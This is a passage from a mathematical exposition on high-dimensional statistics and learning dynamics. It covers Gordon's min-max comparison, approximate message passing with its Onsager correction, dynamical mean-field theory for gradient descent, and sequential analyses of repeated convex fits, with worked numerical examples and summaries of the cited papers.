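| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.000000002 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |

Simulations by Chandrasekher and colleagues with the same ratio and starting point, 600 parameters and almost no noise followed the finite-sample predictions closely.

A recursion needs a bound that holds at finite n, since the errors of successive steps can add up. The usual localisation argument controls a and b to within about n^(−1/4). This is too coarse at the start, because a random initial vector has a component of only about 1/√p along θ₀, and the argument would need about p² samples per step to resolve it. Chandrasekher and colleagues sharpen the bound on a to about n^(−1/2) by studying how the fit changes when one sample is left out. It follows that, from a random start, both algorithms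 come close to ±θ₀ after on the order of log p steps, with n only slightly larger than proportional to p.

They also study a mixture of two regressions, yᵢ = ±xᵢᵀθ₀ plus noise, where the sign is random and unobserved. Here alternating minimisation loses its speed advantage over a gradient version, because both shrink the angle between the estimate and θ₀ by a constant factor per step. Neither method recovers the length of θ₀ correctly when there is noise.

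The recipe suits any method in which each step is a convex fit to new data. A prox-linear method linearises the model inside the loss around the current vector and penalises the distance moved. In phase retrieval, this gives the least-squares step above plus a multiple of ‖θ − θ_t‖². That penalty depends only on a, c, ν and the previous state, so the recursion still has to track only two numbers. Reweighted least squares for sparse problems penalises θⱼ² divided by the current size of that coefficient, so its recursion has to track the joint distribution of the true and current coefficients.

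All these recursions require new samples at every step. With 600 parameters and 12,000 samples per step, seven steps use 84,000 samples, whereas someone with only 12,000 would reuse them at every step.

### One sample at a time

Online, or one-pass, gradient descent uses each sample for one step and then discards it. The theorem is unnecessary here, because a step involves only one new row x of the data matrix. For the squared loss with step size η/p, the error vector w changes by −(η/p)(xᵀw − σz)x. Averaging over the new sample, and using ‖x‖² ≈ p, gives the change in the squared error R = ‖w‖². If s is the number of samples used so far divided by p, then

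dR/ds = −2ηR + η²(R + σ²).

The first term is the step's average progress, and the second is the noise it adds. For a constant η below 2, R approaches ησ²/(2 − η). With 500 parameters, 1,000 samples, σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and η = 0.5, the error after the full pass is 0.48. Choosing η = R/(R + σ²) at every step lowers it to 0.45. The best ridge fit to the same samples has an error of 0.41, and least squares has an error of 1.

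Other losses need more order parameters. For a classifier on two round Gaussian clouds centred at ±μ, let m = μᵀθ, q = ‖θ‖² and v = m + √q·Z, where v stands for the label times the score on the next sample. A loss ℓ(v) then gives

dm/ds = −η( ‖μ‖²E[ℓ′(v)] + mE[ℓ″(v)] ),

dq/ds = −2η( mE[ℓ′(v)] + qE[ℓ″(v)] ) + η²E[ℓ′(v)²].

The test error at any time is P(Z > m/√q). These equations are a special case of a system that Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi derive in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025). Their system allows many classes with different covariance matrices, provided the matrices share eigenvectors. It tracks the size of the parameters and their overlap with each class mean separately along every eigenvector. They prove that the loss and similar statistics follow the solution with an error that vanishes as p grows, even if the number of classes grows like log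 p. They also found that when the feature variances are very unequal, the classifier aligns mainly with the part of the class means that lies in low-variance directions.

These equations predict no progress when training starts at a point where the average gradient is zero. This can happen if the labels depend on x only through xᵀθ₀. A random start has an overlap m with θ₀ of about 1/√p, and the average loss may be almost flat near m = 0. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, define the information exponent k as the order of the first non-zero derivative of the average loss at m = 0. Up to logarithmic factors, online gradient descent finds θ₀ with about p samples if k is 1 or 2, and about p^(k−1) if k ≥ 3. With far fewer samples, its overlap with θ₀ stays near zero.

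A short calculation explains why the search needs on the order of p^(k−1) samples. Near zero the overlap m grows as dm/ds = ηm^(k−1), up to a constant, so escaping from a starting value of 1/√p takes s of order p^((k−2)/2)/η. The noise moves m by about η√(s/p), which must not exceed 1/√p, so η can be at most about 1/√s. Together these give s of order p^(k−2), hence p^(k−1) samples. For 1,000 parameters and k = 3, that is about a million samples. Ben Arous and colleagues show that when k ≥ 2 the initial search uses almost all of the samples, since the final descent takes a number proportional to p.

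Reusing samples can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that takes two gradient steps on each sample before discarding it. For the loss 1 − yŷ, where ŷ = σ(wᵀx) is the output of a single unit with non-linear activation σ, the gradient is −yσ′(wᵀx)x. A trial step of size ρ changes wᵀx by ρyσ′(wᵀx)‖x‖². The gradient at the trial point therefore contains y² and higher powers of y, so the algorithm effectively trains on transformed labels as well.

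For example, let y = z³ − 3z with z = xᵀθ₀. Here y is uncorrelated with z and with z² − 1, so k = 3 and one-pass descent needs about p² samples. But y² is correlated with z² − 1 (the average of their product is 36), which gives an exponent of 2. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that, for every polynomial function of xᵀθ₀, the two-step method reaches an overlap that stays above a positive constant with order p·log²p samples. Some functions of several directions remain hard, including sparse parities, which are products of the signs of a few coordinates.

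The method discards each sample after its two steps, so the current vector is still independent of the next sample, and a recursion on a few overlaps is still possible. Repeated passes over one dataset destroy this independence.

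## Can gradient steps that reuse the same data be tracked exactly?

We can exactly track gradient steps that reuse the same data, as long as the number of steps stays fixed while n and p grow. Each product of G with a known vector leaves the rest of G Gaussian, so we can follow the algorithm one product at a time.

### Conditioning on products

Let v be a fixed unit vector, and suppose we observe a = Gv. Each row of G splits into a component along v and a remainder perpendicular to v, which are independent because the row is Gaussian. Given a, the matrix therefore has the same distribution as

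G = avᵀ + G̃(I − vvᵀ),

where G̃ is a fresh Gaussian matrix. Now choose a vector u of length n, which may depend on a in any way, and observe b = Gᵀu. Once a is fixed, u is fixed too, so b is a linear measurement of G̃. We can split again, this time along u. If c is the part of b perpendicular to v, then

G = avᵀ + ucᵀ/‖u‖² + (I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²)G̃(I − vvᵀ),

again with a fresh G̃. The part of b along v adds no information, because vᵀb = aᵀu.

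The same step can be repeated, and each new vector may depend on everything observed so far. With 1,000 samples and 500 parameters, ten products with G and ten with Gᵀ fix 14,900 linear combinations of the 500,000 entries. The other 485,100 dimensions stay exactly Gaussian.

Erwin Bolthausen developed this Gaussian conditioning to study spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, applied it to the recovery of sparse signals.

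### Two gradient steps by hand

Take the linear model y = Gθ₀ + σz and run gradient descent on the squared loss from θ = 0 with step size η/n. With the error w_t = θ_t − θ₀ and the residual r_t = y − Gθ_t = σz − Gw_t, each step is

w_{t+1} = w_t + (η/n)Gᵀr_t.

The first product, Gw₀, is a Gaussian vector, so r₀ has independent entries of variance τ₀² = σ² + ‖w₀‖². The second product, Gᵀr₀, has a known part close to −nw₀ and a fresh part. This gives

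w₁ = (1 − η)w₀ + ητ₀h/√n,

with h a standard Gaussian vector of length p.

For the third product, Gw₁, G is no longer fresh. The vector h came out of Gᵀr₀, so the known part of G maps h back onto r₀. Working this out gives

r₁ = (σz − q₁) − ηγr₀,

where q₁ is Gaussian with variance ‖w₁‖² per entry, as if a new matrix had multiplied w₁. The last term is a memory of the first step. The first step moved the fit towards these particular samples, which lowered their residuals by more than it would lower those of new samples.

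Let γ = η = 0.5 and σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1. After one step the mean squared residual is 0.875 on the training samples and 1.5 on new ones. The second step then gives

w₂ = (1 − η)w₁ + η²γw₀ + noise.

The middle term is again a memory term, and the new noise is correlated with the noise of the first step. Together these give ‖w₂‖² = 0.4375. With 1,000 new samples at the second step, the error would be 0.3125.

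For the squared loss, random matrix theory gives an independent check. The error after t steps is an average of a polynomial in the eigenvalues of GᵀG/n, and the moments of those eigenvalues are known. It also gives 0.4375, and it supplies the later steps:

| Step | Error, same samples | Error, new samples at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.242 |
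| Limit | 1 | 0.200 |

When every step reuses the same samples, the error starts to rise after the second step and ends at the least-squares value. A calculation that treats G as fresh at each step misses this overfitting.

### Message passing for the Lasso

Since the memory term is known, an algorithm can add it back. Approximate message passing (AMP), which Donoho, Maleki and Montanari proposed in 2009, does this. For the Lasso it repeats two lines:

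r_t = y − Gθ_t + (k_t/n)r_{t−1},

θ_{t+1} = soft(θ_t + Gᵀr_t/n; s_t).

Here k_t is the number of non-zero entries of θ_t, and s_t is a threshold chosen in advance. Without the term (k_t/n)r_{t−1}, this is iterative soft thresholding, a standard gradient method for the Lasso. The extra term is called the Onsager correction, after a similar correction in statistical physics.

The coefficient k_t/n follows from the conditioning formula. The iteration starts from θ₀ = 0, so r₀ = y. The first thresholding is applied to θ₀ + τ₀h/√n, and its output θ₁ is still correlated with h. Through the known part of G, this correlation adds a multiple of r₀ to Gw₁, with coefficient (h·θ₁)/(√n·τ₀). Soft thresholding has slope 1 where its output is non-zero and slope 0 elsewhere, so Gaussian integration by parts gives h·θ₁ ≈ τ₀k₁/√n. The coefficient is therefore approximately k₁/n, and the correction cancels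 the term (k₁/n)r₀.

With the correction in place, each step behaves as if it used a new matrix. Write the threshold as s_t = a_tτ_t/√n, and let B be a rescaled true coefficient, as in the Lasso calculation. The noise level then follows the recursion

τ²_{t+1} = σ² + γ·E[ (soft(B + τ_tZ; a_tτ_t) − B)² ], with τ₀² = σ² + γE[B²].

State evolution is a deterministic recursion for statistics of the iterates. Bayati and Montanari proved that it gives the correct limit after any fixed number of steps, whether the algorithm uses soft thresholding or another Lipschitz function (one whose slope is bounded).

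AMP only partly resembles an algorithm that uses fresh data at each step. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2021) explains that AMP's noise vectors are correlated across steps, whereas new matrices would make them independent. A larger recursion also predicts these correlations, and so gives the overlap between any two iterates, which the CGMT does not provide.

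In the running Lasso example, with 50 non-zero coefficients among 500 and a = 1.5, state evolution predicts a squared error of 1.25 at the starting point and 0.401, 0.256, 0.230 and 0.225 for the first four iterates. The predicted errors converge to 0.224, the error that the min-max theorem gave for λ = 46.7.

The agreement is no coincidence. At a fixed point the first line becomes r = (y − Gθ)/(1 − k/n). Substituting this into the second line gives

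Gᵀ(y − Gθ) = (n − k)s·v,

where vⱼ is the sign of θⱼ if θⱼ is non-zero, and lies between −1 and 1 otherwise. This is the optimality condition of the Lasso with λ = (n − k)s, so every fixed point of AMP is a Lasso solution. The vector before thresholding, θ + Gᵀr/n, equals θ + Gᵀ(y − Gθ)/(n − k), which is the debiased Lasso. Its divisor n − k, in place of the older n, is therefore the Onsager correction.

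In a second paper, Bayati and Montanari proved that the AMP iterates converge to the Lasso solution in this setting. This proves the Lasso error formula without a min-max comparison. Iterative soft thresholding has the same fixed points when its threshold matches λ, but in simulations its iterates do not follow this state evolution.

Later work has relaxed many of the conditions. Montanari (2026), in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, lists versions for non-Gaussian independent entries, for entries of unequal variance, and for updates that do not act on each coordinate separately. *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity* (2024) uses the same conditioning when the number of nonzero coefficients grows more slowly than p.

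### Gradient descent as message passing with memory

Ordinary gradient descent has no Onsager correction, but we can still describe it by keeping the memory terms. Suppose an algorithm multiplies vectors by G or Gᵀ and applies Lipschitz functions to all the results so far. Each product then equals a Gaussian vector plus a combination of earlier vectors, with coefficients that approach constants as n grows. Subtracting the combination leaves the Gaussian vectors, which follow an AMP recursion, and adding it back recovers the original iterates. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, is therefore AMP with some post-processing.

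Because each of these methods reduces to a form of AMP, none can estimate θ₀ more accurately than the best AMP algorithm does in the same number of steps. When the distribution of the true coefficients is known, that algorithm uses Bayes' rule in place of soft thresholding.

Physicists had reached a similar description earlier, under the name dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). It replaces the run by two random sequences, one for a typical training sample and one for a typical coefficient. For gradient descent with step size η/n on a loss ℓ, let V_t stand for a sample's fitted minus observed value and W_t for √n times a coefficient's error. Then

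V_t = Q_t − ε − Σ_{s<t} M_ts U_s, with U_t = ℓ′(V_t),

W_{t+1} = W_t − η( Σ_{s≤t} K_ts W_s + H_t ).

Here ε is the noise in an observation, and Q and H are Gaussian sequences, independent of each other, with covariances

E[Q_sQ_t] = γE[W_sW_t] and E[H_sH_t] = E[U_sU_t].

The memory coefficients are average responses to a small push at an earlier step:

M_ts = −γE[∂W_t/∂H_s] and K_ts = E[∂U_t/∂Q_s].

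In the two-step example, M₁₀ = ηγ, K₀₀ = K₁₁ = 1 and K₁₀ = −ηγ, which reproduces the terms found by hand. The equations are causal, meaning that everything at step t depends only on steps up to t, so a computer can solve them forward in time without a data matrix. When ℓ is not quadratic, the computer has to estimate the averages by simulating many copies of the two sequences.

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, proved that DMFT describes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They divided time into short steps, reduced the discrete algorithm to AMP, applied state evolution, and then let the step size go to zero. Taking this limit was the main difficulty. They handled it by showing that the DMFT equations define a contraction, a map that brings any two candidate solutions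 closer together, which also proves that the equations have exactly one solution.

The result does not require a convex loss. It covers any fixed number k of parameter vectors, which includes two-layer networks with k hidden units. The data matrix can have any independent centred entries whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The result describes the whole path of a typical coefficient, which gives the distance between the parameters at any two times, such as steps 10 and 50 of training on one dataset.

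But the time horizon must stay fixed as n and p grow. In some problems, gradient descent needs a time of order log p to learn anything, so the theorem does not directly describe the outcome. Celentano and colleagues also match certain fixed points of the equations with stationary points of a limiting variational problem, for convex and non-convex losses, but they do not prove when training approaches those points.

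The same approach covers stochastic gradient descent that revisits its samples. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) proves closed equations for a family of such methods, again by conditioning on one product after another. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) treats a continuous-time version in which Brownian motion represents the sampling noise.

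### A training run as the zero of a Gaussian process

Gordon's comparison can also describe a whole training run. Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, proves this for data from a Gaussian mixture. For simplicity, take a single cloud with mean zero and uncorrelated features. In the original dynamics, step t computes

f_t = Gθ_t and d_t = Gᵀu_t/n,

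where u_t depends on the scores f up to step t and on earlier gradients d, and θ_t depends on earlier scores and gradients. The alternative dynamics uses the same rules for θ_t and u_t but replaces the two products with

f_t = Σ_{j≤t} A_jt g_j + Σ_{j<t} m_jt u_j,

d_t = (1/√n) Σ_{j≤t} B_jt h_j + Σ_{j≤t} k_jt θ_j.

Every step brings new independent Gaussian vectors g_t and h_t, of length n and p. The coefficients A are chosen so that the Gaussian part of the scores has covariances θ_i·θ_j, and the coefficients B so that the Gaussian part of the gradients matches the overlaps u_i·u_j/n. The memory coefficients m and k come from the inner products of the h's with the θ's and of the g's with the u's. At the first step this gives f₀ = ‖θ₀‖g₀ and

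n·d₀ = ‖u₀‖h₀ + (g₀·u₀)θ₀/‖θ₀‖,

with θ₀ now the starting point of the run. The right-hand side is the derivative of the auxiliary term ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw with respect to w, evaluated at θ₀ and u₀. The alternative dynamics thus extends the auxiliary problem from a single fit to a sequence of steps.

The two systems do not match exactly as they stand. In the original dynamics, f₀ fixes the component of Gᵀu₀ along θ₀, but in the alternative dynamics, h₀ adds a random amount in that direction. The same kind of extra variance appeared in the proof of Gordon's comparison, where adding a scalar Gaussian compensated for it.

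Panahi repairs it with two constants, σ > 0 and a real number z, both unrelated to the regression noise σz. The perturbed original dynamics adds independent Gaussian noise of size σ to the scores and σ/√n to the gradients. It also adds random combinations of the θ's to the gradients and of earlier u's to the scores, with weights proportional to √((1 + z²)/n). The alternative dynamics gains matching terms in A, B, m and k. The two systems then have identical distributions for every such σ and z, every n and p, and every number of steps, whether or not the loss is convex.

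The proof treats the entire run as one unknown vector ξ, which stacks all the scores and gradients. For a fixed candidate ξ, the mismatch between ξ and the values that the update rules would produce from it is a Gaussian vector plus a fixed vector, because G enters linearly. The actual run is the only ξ with zero mismatch. As in the proof of Gordon's inequality, we then move gradually from one process to the other and differentiate the mean of a test function evaluated at the ξ where the mismatch is zero.

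The derivative vanishes if two kinds of averages agree between the processes at every ξ. One is the covariance of the mismatch with itself, and the other involves the mismatch and its derivative in ξ. Covariances between distant candidates ξ and ξ′ do not matter. The second condition only has to hold for matrices that can arise from a sequential procedure. Later steps in such a procedure never influence earlier ones, so several terms that would otherwise disagree drop out. The result is an equality, whereas Gordon's inequality goes in only one direction.

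As n and p grow at a fixed ratio, the terms with z vanish and σ can shrink to zero, so the perturbed run approaches the real one. If the overlaps also settle to constants, the alternative dynamics becomes the DMFT equations. Panahi proves this convergence for a fixed number of steps and Lipschitz updates, but assumes the limiting equations have a solution and the overlaps concentrate around their means. Celentano and colleagues need no such concentration assumption for data with independent entries. But Panahi's result allows data from several clouds with different means and covariances, and it includes an exact statement that holds before any limit is taken.

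That exact statement still applies to a perturbed run. The perturbation would disappear if σ were 0 and z² were −1, which no real z allows. Panahi claims, without proof, that one can recover an average under the real dynamics at finite n and p by computing it under the alternative dynamics as a function of z, extending that function analytically to z = √−1, and letting σ go to zero.

We can check the claim directly for the first gradient. With σ = 0 and u₀ given, the average of ‖n·d₀‖² over the remaining randomness is (p + z²)‖u₀‖² + (g₀·u₀)² in the alternative dynamics. Setting z² = −1 replaces p with p − 1, which is correct because one of the p directions is already known. The claim remains open for later steps, which depend on z in a more complicated way.

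This approach has some numerical support. Panahi tested it on a one-layer classifier trained on two Gaussian classes, with 2,000 samples and 2,000 parameters. DMFT predicts the average training error but not its fluctuation between datasets. To estimate the fluctuation, Panahi computes the average H at z = 0 and z = 1 and extrapolates to z² = −1 as 2H(0) − H(1). With a smooth activation function, log(1 + eˣ), the estimate was close to the variance over 100,000 simulated runs. With ReLU it was inaccurate, possibly because the function's corner prevents the analytic extension. Panahi also expects DMFT itself to fail when the number of steps is comparable to n, because small corrections then accumulate.

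### Message passing from the min-max theorem

Malik and Hassibi connect AMP and the CGMT by comparing optimality conditions. Suppose that the same error w, residual vector u and subgradient v (the vector of signs in the Lasso condition above) solve both the primary and the auxiliary problem. The primary conditions are

u = y − Gθ̂ and Gᵀu = λv.

With the sign of h reversed, which does not change its distribution, the auxiliary condition for w is

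(gᵀu/‖w‖)w − ‖u‖h + λv = 0.

Write gᵀu/‖w‖ = nμ and r = u/μ. Replacing λv by Gᵀu in the auxiliary condition and dividing by nμ gives

θ̂ + Gᵀr/n = θ₀ + (‖u‖/(nμ))h,

and u = y − Gθ̂ becomes

r = y − Gθ̂ + (1 − μ)r.

These are the fixed-point equations of AMP. The scalar analysis shows that μ tends to 1 − k/n, so 1 − μ is the Onsager coefficient. In the limit, the auxiliary vector h is the noise in the debiased estimate, and the auxiliary vector g is the noise that the fitting error adds to the corrected residual, r ≈ σz + ‖w‖g.

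The argument assumes that some g and h make the two problems select exactly the same solution, and that these g and h are still independent standard Gaussian vectors, independent of the true coefficients and the noise. This matching assumption does not follow from the theorem, which does not construct g and h from G. The argument also assumes that both problems select the same subgradient, but this matters only where the penalty has corners.

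Malik and Hassibi suggest avoiding both assumptions by defining r from the primary solution alone and proving that θ̂ + Gᵀr/n behaves like the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise. Known debiasing results for the Lasso lend some support to this approach. Malik and Hassibi also extend the derivation to general smooth convex losses, where it recovers the fixed point of generalised AMP.

Iterating the fixed-point equations gives an algorithm, and Malik and Hassibi hope to find new AMP-like methods this way when the usual derivation is unavailable. But the CGMT describes only the end point, so showing that the algorithm's steps follow a state evolution would require a separate proof, by conditioning or another method.

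### The methods side by side

The last row of the table is leave-one-out analysis, the method behind the universality proofs and the sharper bounds for phase retrieval.

| Method | What it tracks | May steps reuse data? | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGMT | Optimal value and solution of one fit | No | Convex, corners allowed |
| Message passing | Every iterate of a corrected algorithm, and their overlaps | Yes, for a fixed number of steps | Convex or not, with Lipschitz updates |
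| Dynamical mean-field theory | Whole path of gradient methods, with memory terms | Yes, for a fixed time horizon | Convex or not, with smooth gradients |
| Random matrix theory | Whole path, through the eigenvalues of GᵀG | Yes | Mainly squared |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of one sample on a fit, and so its fitted score | Yes, if removing a sample changes the fit little | Mostly convex, with a stable solution |

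## Can the theorem be applied to repeated convex fits on the same data?

The theorem can be applied to a fixed number of repeated fits with smooth penalties. Gaussian conditioning accounts for the information about G contained in the earlier fits, and the min-max theorem is then applied to the part of G that remains random. The error bound becomes much weaker with each fit.

### Two regressions on the same patients

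The hospital needs two fits to estimate the average recovery score of all its patients. Celentano and Wainwright assume that a patient's score is linear in the features, with coefficients θ₀, and that a patient with features x reports the score with probability π(xᵀθ_a), where π is a known increasing function. The features are Gaussian with a known covariance. No method can estimate θ₀ or θ_a accurately in the proportional regime, but the hospital only wants the average score.

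The patients who report are not typical. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the average feature vector among reporters is shifted by α₁θ_a, where α₁ is the mean of π′ divided by the mean of π. In one simulation, θ₀ and θ_a are the same unit vector and π(v) = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−v)), which gives α₁ ≈ 0.34. The reporters' average score is therefore about 0.34, while the average over all patients is zero.

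One remedy is to regress the score on the features among reporters, then average the predictions over all patients. Least squares works if there are more reporters than features. Its coefficients are inaccurate, but their errors point in random directions and almost cancel in the average. Over 1,000 simulated datasets per sample size, this estimate had no significant bias, and its variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Weighting each reported score by the inverse of its estimated reporting probability left a bias that did not shrink as the sample size grew.

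With fewer reporters than features, least squares has no unique solution, so the analyst has to add a penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. If a ridge fit recovers 60% of the coefficient along θ_a, the predictions remove 60% of the 0.34 shift and leave a bias of about 0.14, however many patients there are.

Debiasing, as in the Lasso calculation, can remove such a bias, but the correction must use the feature covariance among reporters, which differs from the covariance among all patients. In the simulation above, the variance along θ_a is 0.89 among reporters and 1 among all patients. Using the covariance among all patients therefore makes the correction 11% too small in the direction that matters most. The covariance among reporters depends on θ_a, which the hospital can't estimate accurately.

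Celentano and Wainwright replace θ_a with a debiased estimate from the second regression, which predicts who reports. It equals θ_a plus noise spread over all p coordinates, so its inner product with any fixed vector is nearly correct. But its inner product with the errors of the score regression is wrong, because both fits use the same patients. For unit-variance features, the overlap of the two noise vectors is approximately γ times the average over patients of the product of their residuals in the two fits, with each residual rescaled as in the debiased Lasso. Patients who did not report contribute zero to this average.

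To predict this overlap, we have to analyse the second fit conditional on the first solution. The known part of the data matrix then adds fixed terms to the second payoff, and these terms account for the dependence between the fits. The min-max comparison replaces the fresh Gaussian part of the matrix with two random vectors.

The resulting estimate of the average score is consistent, and simulations suggest that its error falls like 1/√n. Celentano and Wainwright also prove an exponential tail bound, which limits the probability of large errors at finite n. They do not expect this bound to give the correct rate, and they suspect that a Gaussian comparison may be unable to prove that rate. Their conditions exclude the Lasso, because the penalties must be smooth and strongly convex, and they also exclude the logistic loss.

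### Updates that solve a whole problem

Celentano and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 to any fixed number of steps. Each step uses one of two kinds of update to produce a vector w_k of length p and a vector u_k of length n.

In a first-order update, w_k is a Lipschitz function of Gᵀu_{k−1} and the earlier w's, and u_k is a Lipschitz function of Gw_{k−1} and the earlier u's. In a saddle update, the pair solves

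min over w, max over u of { uᵀGw + R_k(w) − L_k(u) }.

The penalty R_k may depend on the earlier w's, and L_k on the earlier u's. An algorithm may mix the two kinds of update in any order.

The proximal point method fits this form directly. With the squared loss,

R_k(w) = (λ/2)‖w − w_{k−1}‖² and L_k(u) = ½‖u‖² + σuᵀz.

If the method starts from θ = 0, the first step is ordinary ridge regression. The second step is the ridge refit of the residuals, for which the unmodified theorem gave a wrong answer.

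Alternating minimisation for phase retrieval also has this form once we add a ridge penalty. Its L_k contains the signs of Gθ_{k−1}, but it depends on G only through the observations and earlier u's, because the optimality condition of the previous step implies that Gθ_{k−1} equals u_{k−1} plus the signed observations of that step. However, the proof of the error bound treats each solution as a Lipschitz function of the earlier ones, and the sign function is discontinuous at zero. The analogous method for a mixture of two regressions replaces the sign with a smooth weight, which suits the proof better.

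### State evolution with memory

The state evolution for these updates extends the equations for gradient descent. The products of G with the iterates behave like

Gw_k = g_k − Σ_{ℓ≤k} M_kℓ u_ℓ,

Gᵀu_k = h_k + n Σ_{ℓ≤k} K_kℓ w_ℓ.

The g's are Gaussian vectors of length n, and the covariance between corresponding entries of g_j and g_k is w_j·w_k. The h's have length p, and their covariances are u_j·u_k. The memory coefficients are again responses to a small push:

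M_kℓ = −Σⱼ E[∂w_kj/∂h_ℓj] and K_kℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ E[∂u_ki/∂g_ℓi].

For a saddle update, we combine these with the optimality conditions Gw_k = ∇L_k(u_k) and Gᵀu_k = −∇R_k(w_k). The sums include the ℓ = k term because the solution depends on the noise of its own step. For a first-order update, M_kk and K_kk are zero.

Two proximal point steps show how the equations work. Take n = 1,000, p = 500, σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and λ = 500. The first step gives

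w₁ = −(h₁ + λθ₀)/(λ + nK₁₁), with M₁₁ = p/(λ + nK₁₁) and K₁₁ = 1/(1 + M₁₁).

Hence M₁₁ = 0.414 and K₁₁ = 0.707, and the squared error is 0.414, as before. At the second step, M₂₂ and K₂₂ have the same values, and the memory coefficients are M₂₁ = 0.207 and K₂₁ = −0.104. The solution is

w₂ = ½w₁ − h₂/1207.

The entries of h₁ and h₂ have correlation 0.96, whereas they would be independent if each fit used a fresh matrix. Summing all the terms gives ‖w₂‖² = 0.503, which matches the value from the eigenvalues of GᵀG. Treating G as fresh gave 0.561.

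The equations also give the overlap w₁·w₂ = 0.414, which equals ‖w₁‖². We can check this without random matrix theory. The step w₂ − w₁ equals −λ times the derivative of the ridge fit with respect to λ. The derivative of ‖w₁‖² is zero at the best penalty, λ = 500, so the step is nearly orthogonal to w₁.

The state evolution reduces to the scalar equations for a regression when there is a single saddle update, and to the recursion for message passing when all updates are first-order. The updates need not act on each coordinate separately, so the penalty can involve, for example, θᵀΣ⁻¹θ for a covariance matrix Σ.

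Celentano and colleagues prove that the equations have exactly one solution at every step. As in the max-margin analysis, they find a convex-concave problem with the same optimality conditions. This problem is infinite-dimensional because its variables are random vectors. The natural candidate, an averaged version of the auxiliary problem, is not convex-concave when an inner product such as gᵀu is negative. They therefore restrict the problem to vectors whose average inner product with the new noise is non-negative, then show that the restriction does not change the solution.

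### The sequential theorem

The proof is by induction on the steps, assuming at each one that the state evolution correctly describes all earlier steps. A first-order update needs only Gaussian conditioning. The argument for a saddle update has four parts.

We first condition on the earlier iterates, which splits G into a known part G_known and a random part P_u G̃ P_w. Here G̃ is a fresh Gaussian matrix, P_u removes the components along the earlier u's, and P_w removes those along the earlier w's. G_known is close to a combination of the earlier vectors g, h, w and u, with predicted coefficients that we get from the state evolution.

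Second, we apply the theorem to the fresh part alone. With new Gaussian vectors g and h, the auxiliary problem is, up to negligible terms,

min over w, max over u of { ‖P_w w‖gᵀu + ‖P_u u‖hᵀw + uᵀG_known w + R_k(w) − L_k(u) }.

Given the past, the last three terms are a fixed convex-concave payoff, so the theorem's conditions hold. The earlier iterates are fixed too, so the forbidden set in the localisation argument may depend on them. This removes the obstacle that made the argument fail at the second stage.

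Third, we need the value of the auxiliary problem. In a single regression we could reduce it to a few scalars, but this is not possible with general penalties. The auxiliary problem may also have no saddle point, since it need not be convex-concave. Celentano and colleagues instead use the state evolution to construct a candidate pair, w̃ and ũ. Fixing w = w̃ and maximising over u gives an upper bound on the value, and fixing u = ũ and minimising over w gives a lower bound. Both bounds are close to the predicted value.

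Fourth, strong convexity makes the lower bound grow quadratically as w moves away from w̃. The localisation argument then implies that the true solution is close to w̃, and the next step can begin.

The conditioning formula in the first part leaves out the determinant factor described earlier, and a complete proof has to show that this factor does not matter. The two-step ridge calculation matches the exact answer without the factor, which suggests that the predictions are right.

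### Conditions and the error bound

The bound requires three conditions:

- The entries of G are independent Gaussian variables.
- The penalties R_k and L_k are smooth and strongly convex, with curvatures, after scaling, between two positive constants that hold for every step.
- No iterate is a linear combination of the earlier ones in the limit.

Refitting least-squares residuals violates the third condition because the update is exactly zero. Celentano and colleagues expect that known techniques can remove this restriction and that the results will extend to non-Gaussian data.

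The second condition matters more in practice. The guarantee still does not cover the hospital that selects measurements with a Lasso and then refits them, because the ℓ1 penalty has a corner at zero and no curvature elsewhere. We could round the corner and add a small ridge penalty, but the constants in the bound depend on the curvatures, so the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets closer to the Lasso. Hard constraints, such as requiring every training point to lie on the correct side, also violate the condition.

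The theorem covers statistics such as squared errors, inner products between iterates, and averages of smooth functions over the coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ, each is within

C·(T!)²·( log(10T²/δ)/n )^(2^(−T))

of its prediction after T steps, where C does not depend on n. The exponent is ½ for T = 1, ¼ for T = 2 and 1/32 for T = 5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sample of n = 1,000,000 gives the following bounds when every step is a saddle update:

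| T | Error bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.65 |

Lowering the last bound to 0.1 would take 10³² samples. The factor (T!)², which the table leaves out, is 14,400 for T = 5. So the theorem shows that the predictions become exact as n grows, but for more than two or three steps its bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic dataset.

The exponent halves because the proof locates each solution through its optimal value. As in a single fit, an uncertainty of ε in the value leaves an uncertainty of √ε in the position. That uncertainty enters the payoff of the next step, where the proof takes another square root. A first-order update is Lipschitz, so it multiplies the error by at most a constant. If all updates are first-order, the exponent stays at ½ for every T.

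Celentano and colleagues call the shrinking exponent "an artifact of our analysis". The ridge example supports this view, because the errors after both steps fluctuate by about 1/√n and are smooth functions of the noise and the spectrum of GᵀG. Chandrasekher and colleagues used leave-one-out analysis to obtain fluctuations of this size for one component of the solution, with fresh data at every step. Nobody has yet extended that argument to repeated saddle updates on the same data.

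### Why about log n steps is a real barrier

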